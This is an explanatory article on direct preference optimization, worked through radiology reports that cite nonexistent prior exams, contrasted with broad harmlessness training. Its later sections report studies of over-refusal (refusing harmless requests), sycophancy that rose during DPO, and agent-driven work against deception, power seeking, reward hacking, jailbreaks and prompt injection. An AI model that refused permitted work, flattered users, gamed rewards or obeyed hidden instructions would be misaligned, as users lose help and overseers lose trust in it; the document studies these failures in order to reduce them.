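# Removing a specific failure from a domain-specific language model with preference pairs

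## What preference pairs teach a model

A language model built for one job can do it well and still have a fault that its users know well. Models that draft radiology reports, for example, have long referred to prior exams that were not in their input. Given a single chest X-ray, such a model may write that the heart is "unchanged from the prior exam". Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, point out that radiologists lose time checking such lines, and that "cardiac size is unchanged" leaves a reader unsure whether the heart is a normal size.

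Preference training can remove a fault like this after the model has learned its job. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Here the prompt would be the X-ray, the rejected answer would be a report that cites the missing exam, and the preferred answer would be the same report without the citation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on such pairs with a single loss, the number that training reduces. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is now standard.

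Preference pairs include the unwanted sentence because of how a model assigns probability to text and how ordinary training changes those probabilities.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one of them, appends it, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

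$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x the prompt (with the image, if there is one), y the answer, T its length in tokens, $y_t$ its token number t, and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of 60 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of −13.4, which is a probability of about 1.5 in a million. Since even an ordinary answer is improbable as a whole, what matters in training is how its log-probability changes. An increase of 1 multiplies the probability by 2.72, and a decrease of 3 divides it by about 20.

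Developers first train a general model on a very large body of text, then make it domain-specific by continuing the training on material from one job or field. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) defines fine-tuning as this second step. The model also picks up the phrasing habits of the new material. Radiologists write many of their reports with an earlier exam at hand, so "unchanged" becomes a likely word after "the heart is", even when the model's input includes no earlier exam.

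### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The obvious remedy is to collect good reports and train on those. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and y is an example answer. The loss falls as the example becomes more probable. No rejected answer appears in the formula, so nothing in it refers to the sentence that the operators want to stop.

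Probabilities at each step must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. But the loss does not depend on which of them fall. Suppose that after "The heart is" a model gives "enlarged" a probability of 0.30, "unchanged" 0.30 and everything else 0.40, and that SFT on a report containing "enlarged" raises that word to 0.50. The loss at this step is now 0.693, whether "unchanged" has stayed at 0.30 or dropped to 0.02. In practice, a training step does lower the probabilities of competing tokens, especially the likelier ones. But this happens only in contexts that appear in the example reports, and a clean report contains no sentence that begins "Compared with the previous film". A good report and a faulty one also share most of their lines, so training on the good one can make the faulty one more probable too.

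Experiments support this, at least in the cases tried so far. Banerjee and colleagues used SFT on reports that GPT-4 had edited to remove most references to earlier exams, but their model still wrote 1.28 lines with such references per report, down from 1.34. Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarising model further on preferred summaries alone and saw no significant improvement. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how more SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the developers' own model worse. Their model improved when they paired those same answers with much poorer ones from a small model and trained on the contrast.

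### From comparisons to a reward

Developers were training models on comparisons before DPO, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually begins with SFT. Developers then sample two answers to each prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit a second network, the reward model, that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

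To get from "this one is better" to a score, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

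where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the model that maximises

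$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the model. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift to text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

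The objective is simple to state, but optimising it takes a lot of work. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers during training, scores them and adjusts the weights, which requires running several networks at once. PPO can also weaken the model's other abilities. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, and that mixing in some of the original pretraining made the drops smaller.

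### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For one prompt, the task is to choose π so as to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from π. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

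The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best model for the reward r.

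The ideal model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. When β is small, even a modest difference in reward changes the odds between two answers a lot. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 0.2, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 7.4 with β = 0.1 and by a factor of 1.22 with β = 1.

This formula was known before 2023, and nobody can use it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

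$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward can therefore stand as a comparison between the best model for that reward and the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. The intractable sum is gone. What remains is the probability of the observed preference in terms of two language models, and training maximises that probability over the pairs. As a loss:

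$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (w for "win"), $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and E the average over all pairs in the dataset. Δ(y) is the log-ratio of an answer, which is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. Training no longer requires a separate reward model or sampling. It also no longer needs an explicit penalty for drift, because the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probability of each answer under each of the two models.

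### One pair in numbers

Take a pair of radiology reports and set β to 0.1. At the start the model in training and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. After some training the log-probabilities might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred report | −40 | −39 | +1 |
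| Rejected report | −42 | −45 | −3 |

The gap between the two changes is 1 − (−3) = 4. Multiplying it by β gives 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.599, and the loss has fallen to 0.513. The preferred report is now 2.7 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one is a twentieth as probable. The loss depends only on the gap, not on the starting values of −40 and −42. It would also be 0.513 if the log-probability of the preferred report fell by 1 and that of the rejected one fell by 5, so one way this loss can go wrong is by letting the preferred report become less probable.

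The formula for the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights, makes the role of β clearer:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the reward that the two models imply between them. The last bracket raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, which is the term that SFT lacks. The factor in front of it is a weight. It begins at 0.5 for every pair, stands at 0.40 after the step in the table, and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to separate the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can wreck the model's language. That makes sense, since a log-probability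 has no floor and an unweighted push would go on lowering rejected answers long after they had become rare.

The weight drops to 0.1 once β times the gap reaches 2.2. That takes a gap of 22 when β is 0.1 but 2.2 when β is 1, so a pair loses most of its influence on the model much sooner when β is high. OpenAI lets customers of its fine-tuning service set β between 0 and 2, and describes high values as conservative and low ones as aggressive. Its 2025 guide recommends starting at about 1 but uses 0.1 in its worked example. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Nobody seems to have a rule for choosing β without trying several values.

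The tokens that two answers share before they first differ add the same amount to both log-probabilities, so they cancel out. From the first differing token on, every difference between the answers contributes to the gap between their log-probabilities, whether or not the person who built the pair intended it. If the preferred reports also happen to be shorter, DPO rewards brevity along with the absence of invented exams.

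### What the 2023 experiments covered

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled task, a small model (GPT-2-large) continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier ranked four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could plot each trained model's reward against its distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at any given distance, even when PPO learned from the classifier itself.

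The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries in 58% of cases. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. In the dialogue task, DPO roughly matched a procedure that needs far more computation, which samples 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

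These models were small by present standards, and the comparisons with PPO depended on how well PPO was tuned. The training also targeted broad qualities, such as the quality of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply. None of the three tasks tested whether preference pairs could remove one specific behaviour without changing the model's other behaviour.

### How developers use DPO now

DPO's ability to work on larger models is no longer in doubt. It has become a middle stage in training much larger general models, between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. The Olmo 3 developers ran this sequence on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with preference pairs for 200,000 prompts. In the 32-billion model, the DPO stage raised a coding score from 75.8 to 81.9 and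 a competition-maths score from 66.2 to 70.7, but the score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what text a model trained on, trains its own models in the same three stages.

The recipe may need changes when it is applied to a different kind of model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The first DPO run, on 150,000 pairs, left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The developers traced the drop to a mechanism that spreads work evenly over the sub-networks. Training with the mechanism on changed the first-choice sub-network for 54% of tokens, compared with only 5% when it was off. Turning it off kept the model's reasoning intact.

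*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with a user. The rate more than doubled in the DPO stage and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Many of the DPO pairs matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and training on those alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model. The developers had meant to teach better reasoning, but the strong and weak models' answers evidently differed in other ways too.

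Some developers now prefer reinforcement learning for this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model so that the feedback applies to the model's current answers rather than to a fixed collection. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, calls reinforcement learning necessary for getting the most out of a model, because DPO fits only the pairs it is given and suffers where they cover too little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns about coverage but treats the two approaches as parts of one family. Limited coverage is a serious problem for an assistant that must handle any request. It matters less for a model that handles only chest X-rays, because a few thousand pairs might cover most of its inputs.

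Commercial guidance has mostly recommended DPO for a different use. OpenAI suggests it for tone, style and other matters of taste, ideally after SFT on some of the preferred answers. But the loss doesn't require the preference to be subjective, so the pairs can also target an objective error, such as a report that cites an exam nobody supplied. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service. It has closed the platform to new users, and eligible existing customers can create training jobs only until 6 January 2027, so a team starting now is more likely to train a model whose weights it holds.

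Such a team rarely needs to retrain all of those weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes them and trains a pair of small matrices for each layer, whose product is added to the layer's weights. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed for training by three times, without slowing the model when it runs. The method suits DPO particularly well because switching off the newly trained matrices restores the starting model, so DPO doesn't need a separate copy as its reference.

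## How removing one failure differs from making a model harmless

The DPO loss is the same whatever the pairs are about. A company can use it to make a chat assistant refuse dangerous requests, and a hospital can use it to stop a report generator from citing exams it never received. But the two projects differ in nearly everything else, including how they state the goal, where they get the data and what goes wrong when training overshoots. The hospital wants to remove one named behaviour, the target failure, while the company is attempting broad harm suppression, which means getting a general model to avoid many kinds of harmful output at once.

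### What a broad programme involves

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a programme. Beam is a general model with 501 billion parameters, and its developer, Reflection, releases the weights. For the safety training, Reflection took a separate copy of the pretrained model and worked from a written policy that covers many areas of harm. For each area, it gathered harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that look harmful. In each round of training, the developers trained a model, looked for prompts that made it help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and added these prompts to the data for the next round.

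To produce example answers, the developers put the policy in a model's prompt and sampled several answers to each request, along with the reasoning behind them. A judge model filtered out answers that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The developers then removed the policy from the prompt and ran SFT on the remaining answers and rewritten reasoning, so that the trained model would reason this way without seeing the policy.

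Reinforcement learning came next, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge model passed an answer to a harmful request if the answer refused or turned to something safe, and passed an answer to a harmless request only if it did what the user asked. The judge needed extra context, such as the plain request that a jailbreak disguised.

None of this safety training used preference pairs, but it shows what making a model harmless demands and how refusing more harmful requests can mean helping with fewer harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A final step merged the safety-trained model with one trained for capability, which lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. In Reflection's own tests, the released Beam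 refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The harmless requests seem to come from the same sensitive areas as the harmful ones, so Beam probably fails to help much less often in everyday use.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is a natural result of broad harm suppression. A refusal is a safe reply to any harmful request, so a model can reduce all kinds of harm at once just by refusing more often.

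Researchers measure over-refusal with safe prompts that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A classifier model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

The refusal rate can be very high within one field. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time. That figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and Anthropic has released newer models since, so its rough size matters more than its exact value. On the full set, which also contains more worrying prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only 0.6%. Some models' refusal rates changed greatly when the prompts were framed differently,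 with Amazon Nova Pro's rising from 0.6% to 86.7%.

Smaller models may find it harder to tell innocent requests from harmful ones. When Reflection's developers enlarged their safety-trained model from 100 to 501 billion parameters and kept the data the same, over-refusal fell by almost half, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. This is only one comparison on a preliminary test, but it should worry anyone who plans to put a small model through general safety training and then use it in a laboratory or clinic, where alarming words are routine.

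### Where the two aims diverge

A team can often state a target failure in one sentence, such as "the report refers to an exam that is not in the input". Two radiologists would usually agree on whether a given report does that, and it is an error whoever requested the report. Harm has no comparable definition, because what counts as harmful depends on the policy and sometimes on who is asking. For example, the same question about a toxin may come from a poisoner or a pharmacologist.

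Banerjee and colleagues note that harmfulness may affect every part of a rejected answer, whereas many clinical faults occupy a small, self-contained part. A refusal and instructions for making a weapon differ from the first sentence on, but two radiology reports may differ in only one line, and the rest of the rejected report may be correct. Training against that whole report risks discouraging the correct lines too, so removing a single fault requires more care over where in the answer the loss applies.

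The two tasks also differ in what the model should write instead. For most harmful requests, the preferred answer is a refusal or a change of direction, so the user doesn't get what they asked for. A target failure usually has a correct alternative that still gives the user what they need. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" can become "Consolidation is present". But a line like "The heart is unchanged" contains no other finding to keep, so the person who builds the pair has to delete it or look at the image again.

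People try hard to get harmful output from general models, which is why Reflection's developers had to attack their own model repeatedly. Radiologists have no reason to coax a report generator into inventing an exam. If nobody is trying to provoke the failure, the training prompts can closely resemble those the model will receive in use. A domain-specific model can still have adversaries, though. One that transcribes documents from strangers may receive a page with hidden instructions.

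Measuring harmlessness takes many prompts and considerable judgement. HarmBench, a widely used test, has about 400 prompts in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violations. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HELM Safety, a collection of tests that includes HarmBench. Two models grade each answer on a five-point rubric, and the audit counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. The pass rate was 67% on HarmBench but 92% to 94% on the collection's easier refusal tests, so a model's apparent harmlessness depends heavily on which prompts are used. To measure a specific failure, the team can run the model on its ordinary inputs and count the answers that show the failure. This count can still be wrong, but it doesn't have to serve as a proxy for a broader, vaguer property.

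Both kinds of training can overshoot and introduce new mistakes. A report generator trained never to mention earlier exams might omit one that was supplied, and a transcription model trained not to invent words might leave out faint ones. These mistakes lie close to the target failure, so the team knows where to look for them. Harmlessness training can instead cause over-refusal in any subject that resembles a forbidden one.

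### Ten failures, one at a time

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well ten specific failures could be trained out of general models. They left most of the research to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single H200 data-centre GPU. The models being trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents could not use benchmark data or train them on answers from a stronger model.

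The table lists the failures with the median number of training examples in the methods that the agents proposed for each.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Median examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | about 300 |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information inappropriately | 350 |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false | 430–470 |
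| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief at the expense of the truth | 430–470 |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 430–470 |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 900 |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the data | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 2,010 |
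| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 2,800 |

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Each method was measured by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%.

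For each failure, Chen and colleagues held back another benchmark that the agents never saw. Models trained with the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, an audit in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. The trained models did better in almost every case, and the improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri gives the cleaner evidence, because the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

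The narrowness of the training did show when the agents had only one benchmark to work with. On prompt injection, a method developed this way closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark, but it closed 2.0% on a second and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third. On jailbreaks, the winning methods brought almost no improvement on tests they had not been tuned for. This is a serious weakness in a general model because attackers can switch to another kind of attack.

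The check for damage was fairly loose. The researchers tested each trained model on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following exact instructions), and rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the fix for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. A domain-specific model that became 10 points worse at following instructions might well be unfit for release, since its reports may have to follow a fixed format.

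### When the agents chose preference training

The agents tended to settle on one kind of method for each failure. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. Across all 1,601 methods, 56% relied mainly on SFT and 28% on preference optimization.

These shares don't show which method works best, because the agents mostly used whichever method was most common in the literature on each failure. Their choices on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty are more informative, because in both cases they started with SFT and switched to preference optimization around the midpoint, once it was scoring better.

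A further experiment suggests that good examples are not enough, though the sycophancy results might seem to show that they are. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could use. With plain SFT, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap when the agents used public data and 4.5% when they could construct their own. Allowing a KL term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. One version of the KL term gives the frozen copy the question without the user's pressure, and trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities when the pressure is present. This raises the probability of good tokens and also lowers that of sycophantic ones, which plain SFT has no direct way to lower. Rejected answers are therefore not the only way to reduce an unwanted behaviour. Each condition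 was a single run on one small model, so the exact figures could easily change.

Plain SFT did well on deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap with 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The contrast was between prompts containing a planted false statement, which the model had to correct, and otherwise identical prompts in which the statement was true and the model had to accept it. Without the true statements, the model might have learned to contradict everything it read.

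### All ten failures at once

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to broad harm suppression. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by Petri, in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. This time the researchers also rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests than before.

On the smaller of the two models, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best accepted method had a combined score of 21.6, roughly what a model would get by closing a fifth of the gap on every behaviour. The best rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused too much. On the larger model, over-refusal played a part in 84 of 90 rejections. Over-refusal had also been a problem when agents worked on jailbreaks with HarmBench as their only measure. The methods rejected for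 it closed 80.1% of the gap, against 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case on these tests, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

A third run used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best contained around 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

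Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3 and the more than 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat, which are about 125 and 580 times as many. The comparison is imperfect. The 2,400 examples were not necessarily preference pairs, and the early Claude model had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data. The agent also optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%, while the larger datasets were used to train general assistants, for which these ten failures were only part of the concern.

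Within each failure, more data rarely went with better results. The clear exception was power seeking, where the weakest tenth of methods averaged 286 examples and the strongest tenth 530, which is still very little. But Banerjee and colleagues trained on 19,806 pairs for another narrow goal, addressing one fault in radiology reports. Nobody has shown that they needed so many, or that a few hundred would have been enough.

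### The objection that the faults never run out

One objection to fixing faults one by one is that there is always another fault, some fixes make other faults worse, and nobody can build pairs for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues concede that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring, and that without a measure the agents have nothing to improve.

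In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) examine the use of AI agents to make superintelligent systems safe. Developers can't find out whether such a system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal about its real behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at this judgement. They add that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave, so there are more properties to test. In most fields, trial and error eventually exposes a mistake, but here the mistake could be catastrophic before anyone discovers it.

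The objection that a long list of repaired faults doesn't add up to a harmless model seems right for a general assistant, and even more so for the systems Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. It has less force against a report generator, for reasons found in their own argument. The model does one job, and its abilities don't change unless someone retrains it, so its list of faults ought to grow more slowly. The target failure appears in the text, where a radiologist can see it, so the team measures it directly. And if radiologists review every report before it affects a patient, ordinary trial and error can work.

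This reply depends on somebody reading the output, and it leaves unknown faults in place. A model that no longer invents earlier exams may still overlook a tumour, and readers may trust it more than they should because its reports look cleaner. The team can claim only that one behaviour has become rarer. If new faults keep appearing faster than the team can remove them, the base model or its original training data probably needs fixing.

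### When the narrow aim should work

The differences between the two aims suggest conditions under which removing a single failure should be practical. These conditions are still conjectures, and some may prove unnecessary or wrong.

1. People who know the field agree on whether an answer shows the failure, and a detector (a rule, a classifier, a model judge or a human reader) can reproduce their verdict at a reasonable cost.
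2. The failure happens often enough on ordinary inputs for a test of affordable size to reveal a drop.
3. It occupies a part of the answer that one can change while leaving the rest alone.
4. The faulty part has a correct replacement, or the answer loses nothing of value without it.
5. Users don't try to provoke it, and the training prompts resemble those that the model will meet after release.
6. Somewhere between a few hundred and about 20,000 pairs are enough to make it rare.
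7. The team can name the situations in which the same words would be correct, and can test those along with the rest of the model's job.

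## A worked case: radiology reports that cite exams the model never saw

The 2024 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues tests most of these conditions. About half of the starting model's reports referred to an earlier exam that the model had never seen.

A false comparison can waste a radiologist's time and also affect treatment. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a condition wrongly described as stable may be treated too late, and that a wrongly reported worsening may lead to an unnecessary procedure.

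This failure comes from the training data. Banerjee and colleagues, like many others, trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports from a Boston hospital. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) searched the reports for 18 keywords, such as "unchanged" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. Some of these matches don't refer to an earlier exam, such as "degenerative changes" in a spine.

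### The model and its training pairs

The model had three parts. An image encoder turned the X-ray into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converted these into inputs for the language model, and Llama2-Chat-7b, a general model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the report. Banerjee and colleagues first trained this system on MIMIC-CXR in the ordinary way, then used the trained model as both the starting model and the reference model for DPO.

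The prompt contained the X-ray, along with the indication (the reason for the exam) and the comparison section if the original report had them. A comparison section names the earlier exam the radiologist consulted, so some prompts mentioned an earlier exam without including it. In those cases the earlier exam was real, but the model made up the comparison with it. The results may not carry over exactly to a hospital whose prompts never mention earlier exams.

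To build the pairs, the researchers picked 20,000 training reports that contained the string "compar" and so probably referred to an earlier exam. They used these originals as the rejected answers. GPT-4 then edited each report line by line to produce the preferred answer, giving every line one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Edit | Lines in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
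| None | No reference to an earlier exam | "Heart is enlarged" | Kept as it was | 58,178 |
| Partial | A reference, plus information about the current image | "Consolidation has worsened" | Rewritten as "Consolidation is present" | 37,591 |
| All | Nothing usable without the earlier exam | "Heart size is stable" | Deleted | 11,468 |

GPT-4's instructions included worked examples, written with radiologists' help, for whichever of 37 common comparison terms appeared in the report. The instructions also limited "all" to rare cases, so that the edited report kept as much information as possible. After dropping 162 reports with malformed output and a few with nothing left after editing, the researchers had 19,806 pairs. On average, about two and a half of a report's roughly five lines had changed.

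Deleting references to earlier exams can also delete findings. Ramesh and colleagues had people edit their test reports and told them to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. GPT-4 had only the text and couldn't do that, so the preferred report often doesn't mention the heart. Banerjee and colleagues released GPT-4's edited reports as *ReXPref-Prior* (2024) and warned that GPT-4 sometimes deletes extra information or introduces unrealistic wording.

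### Giving the edited lines more weight

To avoid penalising the correct lines in a rejected report, Banerjee and colleagues also tried a weighted loss. Lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted count as relevant and keep their full weight, while the log-probabilities of all other lines are multiplied by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\gamma(y_w) - \Delta_\gamma(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \Delta_\gamma(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\ell_i \mid x, \ell_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell_i \mid x, \ell_{<i})}$$

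Here $\ell_i$ is line i of the report, $\ell_{<i}$ denotes the lines before it, and the weight $w_i$ is 1 for a relevant line and γ for any other. Setting γ to 1 gives the standard loss. At γ = 0.5 a relevant line counts twice as much as any other, and at γ = 0 the other lines drop out of the loss.

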